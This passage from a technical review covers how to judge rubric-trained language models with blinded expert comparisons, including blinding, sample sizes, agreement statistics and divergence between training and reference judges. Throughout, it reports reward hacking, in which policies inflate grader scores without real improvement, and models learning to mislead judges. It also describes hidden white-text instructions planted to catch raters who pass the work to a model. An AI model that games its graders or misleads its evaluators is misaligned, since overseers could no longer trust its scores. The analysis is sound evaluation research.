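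Asking experts to choose between answers also avoids the problem of scores that are too similar to show clearly which answer is better. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), 16 experts rated answers from 1 to 5. Most scores were near the top of the scale, and the average correlation between two experts' scores was only 0.16.

Experts should be free to call a tie. Suppose the two outputs are equally good in 40% of pairs, and the policy wins 70% of the rest. If experts have to choose and pick at random when they see no difference, the policy's win rate will be 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 50% = 62% rather than 70%. Ties can also show where training made no difference. The physicians in *ResidencyRL* called a tie in 2% of cases on overall impression but in 77% on factual accuracy. Goel and colleagues told their experts to use the neutral option sparingly,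 which yields more decisions but probably also more guesses.

A report should give wins, losses and ties separately, because studies calculate win rates differently. A policy with 45 wins, 35 losses and 20 ties has a win rate of 56% if ties are excluded, 45% if wins are divided by all pairs, and 65% if ties count as wins. *CLR-voyance* defines its win rate as a share of all pairs, while *GDPval* combines wins and ties in its main result.

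### How a model can give itself away

Models can still be distinguishable after their labels are removed. Patwardhan and colleagues deleted model names from filenames, but OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes called itself Grok. The researchers left style and content unchanged to preserve the models' original work, and they acknowledge that experts may have been able to infer the source.

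Rubric training makes this problem worse because it can greatly change the length and layout of answers. In the study by Nagar and colleagues, the trained model's answers averaged about 8,300 characters and GPT-5's about 3,000. The trained model also appeared in all three comparisons for each patient, so a physician could have recognized it from one comparison to the next. A rater who recognizes a model may favor it because it is new, or may carry over an opinion from earlier pairs and stop reading closely.

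| Remedy | Clue it addresses | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Delete names, sign-offs and file data | Direct identification | Hides a fault if users would see the sign-off |
| Show every answer in the same plain format | Headings, bullets and bold type | Removes formatting that may help readers |
| Add a length-matched control | Length | More comparisons, and the control may be padded |
| Include pairs from unrelated models | A single recognizable style | Uses expert time on pairs outside the main result |
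| Give each expert only a few pairs | Familiarity that builds up over the session | More experts to recruit and train |

Stock phrases are the hardest clue to remove. Rewriting the answers would hide the phrases but could also correct an error or introduce one, so the experts would no longer be judging what the model wrote. It is usually better to leave the phrases in and measure how well the blinding worked.

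Researchers can check whether the blinding worked by asking raters, after their last pair, which answers they think came from the trained model and how sure they are. With 100 independent guesses, between about 40 and 60 would be correct by chance in 95% of studies. Eighty correct guesses would show that the raters could often recognize the trained model's answers. The question has to come last, because raters who expect it will look for clues.

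Even if raters guess the sources accurately, recognition may not have influenced their preferences. They may assume that the better answer came from the newer model, and if training worked, they will often be right. To avoid this confusion, a separate group can study some labeled answers to other prompts, then guess the source of new answers without judging their quality. If they do no better than chance, the main raters probably couldn't recognize the source either. This method calls for a second group of experts, although people without specialist knowledge can spot most stylistic clues.

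### How many pairs are enough

Let $p$ be the trained policy's true win rate among decided pairs. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing it from 50% in a two-sided test at the 5% level, the study needs about

$$
n = \left( \frac{1.96 \times 0.5 + 0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p - 0.5} \right)^2
$$

independent decided pairs. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection.

| True win rate | Decided pairs needed | Pairs to collect if 20% are ties |
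|---|---|---|
| 55% | 783 | 979 |
| 60% | 194 | 243 |
| 70% | 47 | 59 |

Detecting a win rate half as far from 50% takes about four times as many decided pairs. The developers should therefore decide beforehand the smallest preference that would matter to them. A study with 47 decided pairs would miss a true win rate of 60% almost three times in four, so a nonsignificant result would not show that the two models are equally good.

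Expert time soon becomes the main cost. Goel and colleagues allowed 45 minutes per rating and collected three ratings for each of 100 research goals, a total of 225 hours. At the same pace, rating 243 pairs once each would take about 182 hours, and rating them three times each would take about 547.

### Several ratings of the same prompt

Several experts should judge at least some of the pairs, because a single verdict may reflect one person's taste or a lapse of attention. But three ratings of one pair carry less information than single ratings of three pairs, since a policy that happened to do well on a prompt will tend to win all three ratings. By the earlier formula for judges with correlated errors, if every prompt has $m$ ratings and verdicts on the same prompt have a correlation of $\rho$, then $N$ ratings are equivalent to about $N/(1 + (m-1)\rho)$ independent ones. When wins and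 losses are about equally common, $\rho$ is roughly $2a - 1$, where $a$ is the rate at which experts agree, so 70% agreement gives a correlation of about 0.4. Three ratings of each of 100 prompts are then equivalent to 300/1.8, or about 167 independent ratings. Detecting a 60% win rate would take 117 prompts with three decided ratings each.

Treating correlated ratings as independent can create a false finding. Suppose the policy wins 57% of those 300 ratings. If the ratings were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be 51.4% to 62.6%, which excludes 50%. With an effective sample of 167, the interval is 49.5% to 64.5%, which includes 50%.

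Resampling by prompt handles the problem without an estimate of $\rho$. A program draws 100 prompts at random from the original 100, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It keeps all the ratings for each prompt it draws and calculates the win rate. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of these win rates gives the 95% confidence interval. If a prompt has several sampled answers, as in *GDPval*, they stay together too.

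This interval still accounts only for uncertainty from the choice of prompts. If the same two surgeons rate every prompt, it doesn't show what a third would prefer, no matter how many prompts there are. A larger panel with overlapping assignments is more informative. In pilot studies for *Ideation Arena* (2026), a comparison of AI-written research ideas, four experts each judged about 50 pairs, with enough overlap to measure agreement. For a fixed budget, a reasonable compromise is to collect three ratings on part of the set and one on the rest.

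Reporting only the pairs on which all the experts agreed exaggerates the result. If each of three experts independently prefers the policy 70% of the time, all three will choose it on 34.3% of pairs and all three will reject it on 2.7%, so its win rate among unanimous pairs is 93%.

### Reading the agreement figures

Raw agreement is easy to understand, but it depends on how researchers count ties. In *GDPval*, matching verdicts count as 1, opposite verdicts as 0, and a tie against a win or loss as one half. The experts' agreement averaged 71%. People choosing at random between the two pieces of work would score 50%, or 56% if they also chose a tie a third of the time, so 71% is more modest than it first appears. *MindTailor* (2026) cites an earlier study in which human raters agreed about 63% of the time when ties counted as a separate verdict, and 81% when the researchers left ties out.

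Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

$$
\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}
$$

$P_o$ is the observed agreement, and $P_e$ is the agreement expected if each rater kept the same overall mix of verdicts but assigned them at random.

Kappa can be low for different reasons. In *CLR-voyance*, the two surgeons agreed on 78.2% of pairs with a kappa of 0.034, and the two family doctors agreed on 47.4% with a kappa of 0.051. These kappas imply chance agreement of about 77% and 45%. Both surgeons nearly always chose the trained model, so they would have agreed often even if their few exceptions had been random. The family doctors split their choices and often disagreed.

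Nagar and colleagues correctly treat the surgeons' low kappa as a known quirk of the statistic, but this is only partly reassuring. The raw agreement shows that the surgeons shared a strong preference, while the kappa gives almost no evidence that they responded to the same differences between individual cases. Two people who both preferred longer answers could produce the same figures.

High raw agreement can also be misleading with larger panels. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), at least two of three experts gave the same answer to 92% of multiple-choice questions, but Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that allows more than two raters, was only 0.34. With three equally popular options, at least two of three experts would agree by chance 78% of the time, and with two options they would always agree.

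Agreement also depends on what the experts are judging. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated emotional support from language models. Their kappa was 0.80 for how much a reply soothed the user but 0.40 for how much it endorsed the user's view. The second figure, based on 60 replies, had a confidence interval of 0.04 to 0.64, so a small sample may give only a rough estimate of agreement.

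Experts can agree quite well on an overall verdict. In *LitReview Arena* (2026), which compares AI-written literature reviews, pairs of experts agreed on overall usefulness 86% of the time. Two language models agreed with each other more than 70% of the time on every dimension, even on those where they agreed poorly with the experts. The researchers suspect that both models favored polished prose over well-grounded claims.

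Combining several experts' ratings can give a useful verdict even when the experts often disagree. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), five experts compared ten pairs of AI-written research reports, and two experts agreed only 58% of the time. A language-model judge matched individual experts 68% of the time. Noise in the experts' ratings could explain why the judge matched them more often than they matched each other. Suppose every pair has a correct answer and each expert independently finds it 70% of the time. Two experts will then agree on 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of pairs, and a perfect judge will match each expert on only 70%. The majority of five such experts would be right about 84% of the time. Ten pairs are far too few to confirm this explanation.

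### When the experts are wrong

Averaging doesn't remove an error that the experts share, and haste is a common cause of such errors. The surgeons in *CLR-voyance* took a median of 13 and 18 seconds per decision, and the family doctors took 55 and 36. The trained model's and GPT-5's answers together averaged 11,300 characters, which take about eight minutes to read at an ordinary speed. The timer may have missed some of the reading, but these times seem too short for a careful check of each answer. The surgeons also chose the longer answer in 89 to 99% of decided verdicts, depending on which verdicts the researchers counted. The trained model usually wrote the longer answer, so the data can't separate a preference for its content from a preference for its length.

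Raters may also pass the work to a language model, in which case the comparison records a model's judgment instead of an expert's. After one such case in a pilot, Goel and colleagues hid white text in the instructions. A person wouldn't see it, but a model given the copied text would read an instruction to include a particular phrase or to prefer plan A. Written reasons for each choice make this kind of check possible and help researchers spot raters who misunderstood the question.

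Careful raters can still believe a persuasive wrong answer. In 2024, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained language models on human approval in two tasks: answering questions about long texts and writing programs. Evaluators had three to ten minutes per item. After training, they approved the models' answers more often, but the answers were no more accurate. The rate at which evaluators accepted wrong answers rose by 24 percentage points on the reading task and 18 on the programming task.

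Model judges can also be misled. In the 2026 experiment, a small Llama model learned to mislead judges much stronger than itself. We can't tell from either result how often a specialist with an hour and access to references would be misled. The risk is probably greatest when an answer is fluent, makes many claims and goes beyond the expert's specialty.

A separate accuracy check would catch some of these errors. Another expert takes a random sample of answers, looks up each important claim and records any serious mistakes, without saying which answer is better. If the policy wins the comparison but makes serious mistakes more often, the preference shouldn't count as evidence of improved quality. Goel and colleagues also had raters report how familiar they were with each topic, which lets researchers see whether a preference disappears among raters who know the topic best.

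Some disagreements between raters come from reasonable differences in priorities, not errors. One surgeon in *CLR-voyance* valued exhaustive answers because missing a possibility can amount to negligence, while one family doctor wanted the answer first and fewer low-yield tests because resources are limited. More training or time for the raters wouldn't remove this difference. A pooled win rate would depend mostly on how many raters the researchers had recruited from each specialty, so they should report each group separately. They should also choose a panel that resembles the people who will use the model. A panel for the fever question should include doctors who advise parents by phone, since they know what a worried parent is likely to read and do.

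## What expert comparisons of rubric-trained models have found

Specialists preferred rubric-trained models to their base models more often than not in each of three blinded studies, which covered research plans, online medical consultations and hospital decisions. In contrast, model judges working without a rubric in a study by Mahmoud and colleagues chose the base model on 78.4% of medical prompts. The difference may come partly from who did the judging and partly from how developers trained the models.

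### Research plans

Goel and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model with 30 billion parameters, to turn a research goal into a plan. To create the goals and rubrics, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick read thousands of published machine-learning papers, wrote up to three goals for each and drafted 15 criteria per goal. Claude Sonnet 4 then picked one goal per paper and kept the ten best criteria. One goal is to design an automatic way to improve the manuals that language models read before they use software tools. About half of its criteria repeat the goal's explicit requirements, such as full automation, and the rest cover unstated needs, such as a rule for when to stop revising.

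The training judge was a frozen copy of the base model. Unlike the policy, it was given the criteria and a reference plan, which made grading easier than planning. For each criterion, the judge checked the relevant part of the plan against seven general guidelines, including whether it was specific, free of overlooked flaws and no more costly than necessary. If that part broke any guideline, the plan got no credit for the criterion, which is stricter than giving a point for mentioning something.

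In the expert study, 25 people ranging from graduate students to senior practitioners compared the two models' plans for 100 new goals, with three people rating each pair. They were told that AI had written both plans, which were identified only as A and B. The main question was how useful each plan would be to an average graduate student, on a scale from 1 to 10.

| Question | Trained model's win rate |
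|---|---|
| **Overall usefulness** | **70.0%** |
| Meets the requirements of the goal | 77.1% |
| Would lead to better research outcomes | 73.4% |
| Sound and thorough investigation | 72.5% |
| Clear to carry out | 43.7% |
| Feasible, without unnecessary steps | 36.4% |

The trained model's plans covered more of what the goal required, but they were harder to follow and more complicated than they needed to be. The average usefulness score rose from 7.31 to 7.89. The wording of the questions probably affected the individual results. The soundness question is about which plan proposes a more thorough investigation, so adding checks to a plan helps it there but hurts it on the feasibility question if some of the checks are unnecessary.

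During development, the training judge gave the plans better marks for cost and effort as training went on, while Claude Sonnet 4, acting as a reference judge, gave them worse ones. The experts agreed with Claude on feasibility. The model had overfitted to the rubric on this one quality, though the experts still found it more useful overall.

The criteria written for each goal may have caused the complexity. In a separate experiment with a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, Goel and colleagues trained one policy on the full reward and another on the general guidelines alone. Model judges answering the experts' questions chose the plans from the policy trained on the full reward 63.4% of the time, but rated them more feasible only 16.2% of the time. That policy also trained for twice as many steps, so the difference in reward may not fully explain these results.

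### How firm the 70% is

The abstract describes the 70% as a share of research goals, but the results section gives it as a share of individual ratings. The margin of error is 5.3 points, almost exactly what 300 independent ratings would give. If ratings of the same goal had a correlation of 0.4, as in the earlier example, the margin would be about 7 points. The range would then be 63% to 77%, which would still show a clear preference for the trained model.

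All three experts agreed on 33 of the 100 goals, choosing the trained model for 31 and the other model for 2. This adds little to the 70% result, because three experts choosing independently at that rate would agree on about 37 goals, 34 to 3 in favor of the trained model. The experts may therefore have agreed that the trained model was better on average without agreeing on which of its plans were better. Their real agreement could be higher, though, because tied scores would reduce the number of unanimous goals. If there were no ties, the published figures imply that at least two of the three experts chose the trained model for 81 goals.

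The instructions don't mention randomizing which model's plan was A, and they specify 500 samples, although the results cover 100. Neither point suggests that the main result is wrong, but if the order was fixed, a preference for the first plan could have affected that result.

The experts accepted 73.8% of the criteria for the base model's plans and 79.8% for the trained model's. A jury of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 gave much lower scores, averaging 25.6% for the base model and 31.4% for the trained model on the full test set. By majority vote, the jury rejected about two thirds of the criteria that the experts accepted. The experts had instructions to fail a criterion over any weakness, but they mostly passed it if the plan addressed the point at all.

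Both groups measured a gain of about 6 points despite this disagreement about standards, so the gain is less likely to depend on errors that only language models make.

The jury was less reliable at predicting which plan the experts would prefer.

| Judge | Agreement with the experts' majority | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 75.3% | 0.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.9% | 0.27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50.0% | 0.08 |
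| Majority of the three | 69.2% | 0.30 |

A judge that always chose the trained model would have matched 70% of the individual expert ratings, so 69.2% agreement is unimpressive. The majority's kappa of 0.297 means that it carried only a little information about individual goals. GPT-5 did better alone than as part of the jury, although the margins of error on these kappas are about 0.2. Claude Sonnet 4, which Goel and colleagues had used to choose their checkpoint, agreed least with the experts' preferences.

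### Simulated medical consultations

Liévin and colleagues at Google trained Gemini 3.5 Flash on about 57,000 invented cases to conduct complete telehealth consultations. The agent questions a simulated patient, who may hold back important facts unless asked directly. In one case, a woman with swollen lips says only that she takes "a blood pressure pill", and the agent must ask its name to find the cause. The agent then submits a diagnosis, a level of urgency, a management plan and clinical notes.

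Gemini 3.1 Pro graded each consultation against the case file. It used one general rubric for all cases, with 26 ratings in six groups, mostly on a scale from 1 to 5. With each group's average rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the reward is

$$
r = 3\left(\frac{2D + 3M + H + C + N + S}{9}\right) - P
$$

where $D$ is diagnosis, $M$ management, $H$ history-taking, $C$ communication, $N$ the notes and $S$ conversational style. The penalty $P$ can reach 3 points, enough to wipe out a perfect score. Inventing clinical information costs 2 points and recommending a contraindicated treatment costs 3. Consultations of more than 30 turns also lose up to 1 point.

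For the blinded comparison, the researchers sampled 100 of 299 cases that clinicians had designed. Both models used the same instructions and tools, which engineers had originally tuned for the base model. Board-certified physicians read the two consultations in random order, without model names, and compared them on a five-point scale. The researchers dropped three cases because of discrepancies in the simulation. Of the remaining 97, the trained agent won 85 (87.6%), lost 10 and tied 2.

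| What the physicians compared | Trained agent preferred | Related part of the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness of information gathering | 90.7% | History-taking, communication |
| **Overall impression** | **87.6%** | **No single part** |
| Appropriateness of the management plan | 75.3% | Management |
| Diagnostic assessment | 66.0% | Diagnosis |
| Naturalness and conversational tone | 47.4% | Style |
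| Safety of the management plan | 42.3% | Management, penalties |
| Empathy and tone | 29.9% | Communication |
| Accuracy, without invented facts | Mostly ties | Penalty for invented information |

The low percentages near the bottom reflect ties, not losses. On safety, for example, the physicians preferred the base model in only 3.1% of cases and saw no difference in 54.6%. On accuracy, the few verdicts that weren't ties showed no significant advantage for either model. In the experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues, by contrast, model judges found more factual errors after training. But Google used a penalty for inventing facts, and Mahmoud and colleagues had no similar penalty.

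The largest advantage is in gathering information, which the reward measures with four ratings for social history, medicines, symptoms and exposures. All seven specific dimensions overlap with the reward, so only the overall impression could capture qualities that the reward omits.

Liévin and colleagues describe the raters as a panel of board-certified physicians but don't report how many there were, how they were recruited or how many rated each case. A score of 85 to 10 is far beyond what chance would produce across cases, but without these details readers can't tell how often other physicians would have agreed.

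The trained agent also tended to ask more questions, which may have made it recognizable. During training, the median consultation grew from about 18 to 23 turns.

### Hollow gains within a favorable result

Liévin and colleagues also checked their automatic grader against the physicians, using case-specific rubrics that had not been part of the training reward. Across all 299 cases, the average score it gave rose from 3.93 to 4.43 out of 5. In the 85 cases where physicians preferred the trained agent, the agent's median advantage was 0.61 points. In the 12 cases where they preferred the base model or called a tie, it was still 0.31 points.

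A grader that matched the physicians would have given the agent no advantage in those 12 cases, or a disadvantage. The researchers think the grader favored the agent probably because the agent had trained against similar automatic grading. Twelve cases are too few for a precise estimate, and an agent can meet more criteria but be worse in other ways. Still, the result suggests that some of the rubric gain did not reflect real improvement, even in a model that physicians strongly preferred. The criteria were new to the agent, so holding them out did not remove the bias.

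One consultation shows why thoroughness isn't always an improvement. A 64-year-old man reports two episodes of difficulty speaking that morning, a possible warning sign of a stroke. The base model asks one set of questions and ends the conversation, and its notes list illnesses and medicines that the man never mentioned. The trained agent takes about ten turns to ask about his medical history, family and medicines, then sends him to the emergency department. The reviewing physician preferred the trained agent's history and plan, but asked whether an agent should gather more information in such a case or send the patient to hospital at once.

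In this case the extra questions took little time and prevented a false record. On difficult simulated cases designed to test safety, the agent's rate of missed warning signs, as scored by the training judge, fell from 45.5% to 31.5% after training. But better history-taking did not reduce how often the agent recommended care that was not urgent enough, which was 4.0% of cases before training and 4.5% after.

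The researchers also had oncologists compare 100 cancer consultations without knowing which model had conducted them. They report the oncologists' impressions but no win rate. The oncologists noticed more targeted questions and better explanations of the next steps, but also a tendency to ask several questions at once, which could overwhelm someone who has just learned that they may have cancer. Comments like these can identify a fault that no criterion covers, but they can't show how common it is or whether it outweighs the improvements.

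Informal inspection by developers is weaker still. Goel and colleagues found that removing the penalty for moving away from the base model raised a small policy's rubric score from 23.3% to 29.7%. They looked through the plans and saw no noticeable reward hacking. Such a check can catch repeated text or meaningless lists, but an unnecessary experiment in a plausible plan is much harder to spot. The later expert study found unnecessary complexity in the plans of the larger model, also trained without the penalty.

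### Surgeons and family doctors

Nagar and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on decisions from real hospital records. They cut each patient's stay at a random point and showed Qwen3-8B only the earlier events. Another model used the rest of the stay to write a question, a reference answer and a rubric, so the criteria could draw on what the patient's doctors did next. After reinforcement learning, the researchers merged the changes back into the base model to preserve its general abilities. This also raised the average rubric score from 78.0% to 84.9%.

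Two orthopedic surgeons judged spine cases, and two family doctors judged obesity cases. The table shows how often each group preferred the trained model, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Opponent | Opponent's rubric score | Surgeons | Family doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77.8% | 85.6% (78–91) | 48.0% (41–55) |
| Qwen3-8B, the base model | 75.3% | 89.5% (82–94) | 62.7% (56–69) |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-7B, an open medical model | 51.2% | 94.2% (88–97) | 82.2% (76–87) |

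Both groups preferred the trained model more strongly over opponents with lower rubric scores. The rubric was therefore informative about the order of the models, but much less so about the size of the difference between them. A 7-point lead over GPT-5 went with an overwhelming preference among the surgeons but no clear preference among the family doctors. These figures count ties against the trained model, so the 48.0% doesn't mean that the family doctors preferred GPT-5.

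Most of the trained model's lead over GPT-5 came from completeness, where it scored 80.9% and GPT-5 scored 59.6%. It led by 11 points on accuracy and 4 on use of the patient's context, while GPT-5 led by about 3 points on communication. The trained model's answers were nearly three times as long as GPT-5's. Nagar and colleagues attribute the length to the reward, which encouraged the model to list every clinical step.

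The surgeons may have liked the trained model so much more than the family doctors did because they prefer exhaustive answers. But the two groups also judged different cases, and spine problems may call for longer answers than obesity does. There were also only two doctors from each specialty. Having both groups judge some of the same cases would separate the effect of the doctors from that of the cases.

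The comparison with the base model is more relevant to overfitting than the one with GPT-5. Both the surgeons and the family doctors preferred the trained model to the base model, and the confidence intervals exclude 50%. The trained model also improved on HealthBench, from 0.364 to 0.415. But haste and a preference for length could have influenced the surgeons' choices, so the family doctors' preference rate of 62.7% may better indicate how much the training helped.

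### Approving a rubric and preferring its winners

In a separate task, the same physicians reviewed the rubrics and could reject, rewrite, add or reorder criteria. Nagar and colleagues describe the surgeons' editing as aggressive, but the paper's figures show few changes of wording.

| | Surgeons | Family doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings of criteria | 1,136 | 1,360 |
| Judged relevant | 83.1% | 94.0% |
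| Rewritten | 3.4% | 0.0% |
| Added | 2.7% | 0.0% |

Doctors can agree with every criterion in a rubric and still prefer an answer that meets fewer of them. The surgeons rejected about one criterion in six, a substantial correction, while the family doctors accepted almost all of them and added none. Yet it was the family doctors who saw no clear advantage over GPT-5 in the model that scored highest on such rubrics.

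The result for the research plans was similar but milder. The experts rated 84% of the criteria as at least necessary for a good plan, but they judged plans that met more of these criteria to be less feasible.

The physicians also used the edited rubrics to mark the trained model's answers. They agreed with the automatic judge, Qwen3-32B, on 76.7% of criteria, with a kappa of 0.42. On a scale from 0 to 1, the physicians' and the judge's scores for an answer differed by 0.16 on average, more than twice the trained model's lead over GPT-5. Random errors of this size would mostly cancel out over thousands of answers, but systematic errors would not. Because the physicians marked only the trained model's answers, we can't tell from the data whether the judge scored that model more leniently than GPT-5.

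The physicians' written comments identify several serious weaknesses in the trained model. It gave too little weight to advanced age, sometimes proposed new drugs without mentioning those the patient already took, and too readily inferred acute heart problems, for which it recommended aggressive treatments. By the rubric's count, the model triggered slightly fewer safety criteria than GPT-5 (1.30% compared with 1.79%). The comments don't contradict that result, because they don't give comparable error rates for GPT-5, but they show that physicians can prefer a model's answers and still find dangerous mistakes in them.

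### Whether the judges explain the difference

In the study of research plans, Goel and colleagues also had the three jury models compare plans, using a prompt based on the experts' instructions. The results count against the simplest explanation, that experts prefer rubric-trained answers but language models do not. The table gives the share of comparisons in which each judge preferred the trained model. The model tested in each field was trained on goals from that field.

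| Model and field | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, machine learning | 62.2% | 51.8% | 80.0% |
| Qwen3-30B, medicine | 60.7% | 28.5% | 69.1% |
| Qwen3-30B, eight quantitative subjects | 55.9% | 29.3% | 64.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, machine learning | 57.2% | 66.9% | 95.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, machine learning | 74.4% | 85.6% | 98.3% |
| Gemma-3-4B, machine learning | 54.3% | 70.5% | 88.0% |

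For the model the experts tested, the three judges average 64.7%, not far below the experts' 70.0%. So replacing the experts with models doesn't reverse the result in this field. The training or the instructions must explain much of the difference from the experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues.

Claude's verdicts in medicine complicate this conclusion. When Claude graded the medical plans against the rubrics, the average score rose from 38.8% to 43.5%. When it compared the plans directly, it preferred the trained model only 28.5% of the time. Its verdict reversed without the rubric, as the panel's did for Mahmoud and colleagues. Claude was a poor guide to the experts' preferences in machine learning, so medical experts might well have disagreed with it. But the researchers had human experts compare only the machine-learning plans, and machine learning was the only field where all three judges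 preferred the larger model in at least half of the comparisons.

When GPT-5 was the judge in the hospital study, it matched the surgeons' unanimous verdicts only 43.2% of the time and the family doctors' 69.2%. It preferred its own answer in every comparison with the trained model, which Nagar and colleagues interpret as self-preference. A bias against long answers could also explain this. In earlier experiments, two later OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6-luna, rejected long answers from rubric-trained policies even though the competing answers came from small Qwen models rather than from the judges themselves.

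No single judge worked best for both the surgeons and the family doctors. MedGemma-27B, a medical model, matched 78.4% of the surgeons' verdicts, but its kappa was −0.03, so it did no better than chance at identifying the cases where they departed from their usual verdict. Qwen3-32B matched 85.7% of the family doctors' verdicts, with a kappa of 0.64. A developer who chose a judge by its percentage agreement with the surgeons would have learned little about individual cases.

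The studies differed in their questions as well as their judges. The questions about research plans and the instructions in the hospital study both drew attention to coverage, while Mahmoud and colleagues told their judges to watch for padding and false claims. Ryu and colleagues found that changing only the judge's prompt can produce a difference as large as the one between the expert and model-judge studies.

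### What the training may explain

A favorable result doesn't seem to require a stronger base model. Google started from a frontier model and Goel and colleagues from one with 30 billion parameters, while Mahmoud and colleagues used one with 7 billion. But the three smallest models in the table, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, also beat their own base models under every judge after training. Llama-3.1-8B improved the most, perhaps because its original plans were especially vague.

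Length limits, such as the 750-word limit on research plans, are a more plausible reason. Liévin and colleagues explain that without their penalty for long consultations, the agent tended to run through every possible symptom instead of following a hypothesis. But length limits can't be the whole explanation, because the surgeons preferred the hospital model's answers even though they were very long, and Claude often preferred the base model's medical plans even with the word limit.

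The rewards in two of the expert studies also penalized faults in the answers. Google subtracted large penalties for dangerous or invented content. In Goel and colleagues' study of research plans, a flaw or unnecessary expense could cancel the credit for a criterion. They tested this feature by training Qwen3-4B with and without the general guidelines, and model judges preferred the policy trained with them 69.1% of the time.

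That is the most direct evidence that a richer reward helps, but the two policies trained for different numbers of steps, and the judges' questions resembled the guidelines. The researchers also didn't report a direct comparison between the base model and the policy trained without the guidelines, so that policy may have been an improvement too. Ryu and colleagues gained little by adding two general criteria against padding and false claims. The way the guidelines enter the reward could explain the difference. An answer that fails a separate criterion loses only a few points, which it can earn back elsewhere, whereas breaking a guideline that applies to every criterion is harder to offset.

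Early stopping and model merging could also have helped. Goel and colleagues stopped at step 100, before the training judge's scores diverged from the reference judge's, while Mahmoud and colleagues evaluated their final checkpoint. Nagar and colleagues merged their policy with its base model, which may have undone some harmful changes. The physicians saw only the merged version, so we can't tell from their verdicts what the merging contributed.

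Selective publication may widen the gap from both sides. The developers of each method ran the expert study that supported it, and a team whose model loses an expensive comparison has less reason to publish the result. Researchers who study reward hacking have the opposite incentive, since a policy that games its rubric is a more publishable result than one that improves. The published expert studies do include unfavorable results, such as the low score for feasibility and the family doctors' split verdict on GPT-5, but nobody can estimate from them how many less favorable studies remain unpublished.

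The existing studies therefore make the strength of the base model an unlikely explanation and give some support to richer rewards. They can't separate the effects of length, checkpoint choice and the judges' instructions, because several of these changed at once. In medicine, it is also unclear whether doctors would agree with the model judges, because Mahmoud and colleagues did not have doctors compare the trained and base models' answers. The surgeons and family doctors in the hospital study might well have judged those answers differently.

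## Following the scores through training

In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical training run with a weak judge, the reference panel's score peaked midway and then fell slightly. A developer who compared only the base model and the final policy would see a gain of 11 points and keep the final policy, although an earlier version scored higher. A larger decline would show up in that comparison, but only after the developer had paid for the whole run.

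A developer can save checkpoints at regular intervals and have each one answer the same prompts under the same settings. The developer then plots the training rubric score and an independent measure, such as a reference judge's marks on held-out criteria, against the training step. The divergence point is the step after which the training rubric score keeps rising while the independent measure stalls or falls. The reference judge's version and instructions have to stay fixed, because changing either one partway through can look like a change in the policy. If the developer keeps the answers, another judge can grade them later.

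### Two judges every 20 steps

*Rubric Dropout* trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on RubricHub's medical and science prompts, with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. Every 20 steps, the policy answered prompts from an outside benchmark, and both GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the answers. The medical benchmark was HealthBench Hard, which has 1,000 prompts and physicians' criteria. The science benchmark was a set of 368 ResearchQA prompts that did not appear in training.

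They tracked four quantities. The first was Claude's score, which they used as the best available estimate of quality. The second was the gap between the two judges' scores, which measured how much GPT-4o-mini overrated the policy. The third was the overclaim fraction, the share of criteria that GPT-4o-mini accepted and Claude rejected. The fourth was the training rubric score on the training prompts, which showed whether a remedy worked only by slowing down learning.

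In the medical run with the largest model, both judges' scores rose at first. Claude's peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's climbed to 72%. The gap between them grew from 29 to 44 points. Both judges graded the same answers against the same physicians' criteria, none of which were used in the reward. A developer who used new criteria but kept GPT-4o-mini, the training judge, would therefore have seen only the rising score.

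The table gives the results of ordinary rubric training. All columns except the peak are averages over steps 400 to 600.

| Field and model size | Claude's peak score | Claude's late score | Gap between judges | Overclaim fraction | Training rubric score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, 8B | 31.2 | 28.2 | 40.3 | 40.4 | 98.0 |
| Medicine, 4B | 27.9 | 23.2 | 46.9 | 47.1 | 96.9 |
| Medicine, 1.7B | 19.8 | 16.3 | 50.0 | 57.6 | 97.2 |
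| Science, 8B | 67.5 | 50.4 | 37.2 | 37.3 | 94.8 |
| Science, 4B | 63.2 | 41.6 | 46.6 | 46.7 | 96.2 |
| Science, 1.7B | 50.3 | 34.4 | 48.1 | 48.3 | 92.7 |

The medical declines may be partly noise. Each peak is the highest of about 30 noisy scores, so it is probably a little too high, and the late averages are only 3 to 5 points lower. The science declines are much too large to explain this way. In the 8B science run, Claude's score peaked near step 200 and had fallen 21.5 points by step 600. A constant bias in Claude couldn't cause that fall, although a bias against long, repetitive answers could exaggerate it.

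At step 600, GPT-4o-mini accepted 89.5% of the criteria in science, and Claude rejected almost half of those. Claude accepted a criterion that GPT-4o-mini rejected on 0.1% of criteria in science and 2.5% in medicine.

A similar run by other researchers shows no such collapse. In *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) also trained the 4B model on RubricHub's science prompts for 600 steps. The model's ResearchQA score peaked at 80.0 and still averaged 79.6 over the last 200 steps. They used a newer training judge, GPT-4.1 mini, which may have been harder to exploit.

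The later run also used fewer answers per step, 256 compared with roughly 1,000 in *Rubric Dropout*. The second figure is estimated from the size of that paper's science set and the number of passes through it. All 600 steps of the later run therefore used about as many answers as the first 150 steps of the earlier one, before its score peaked. But both runs made the same number of updates, so the difference in answers doesn't conclusively explain why their results differed. Developers can't assume that a divergence point from someone else's run will apply to their own.

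### Removing criteria at random

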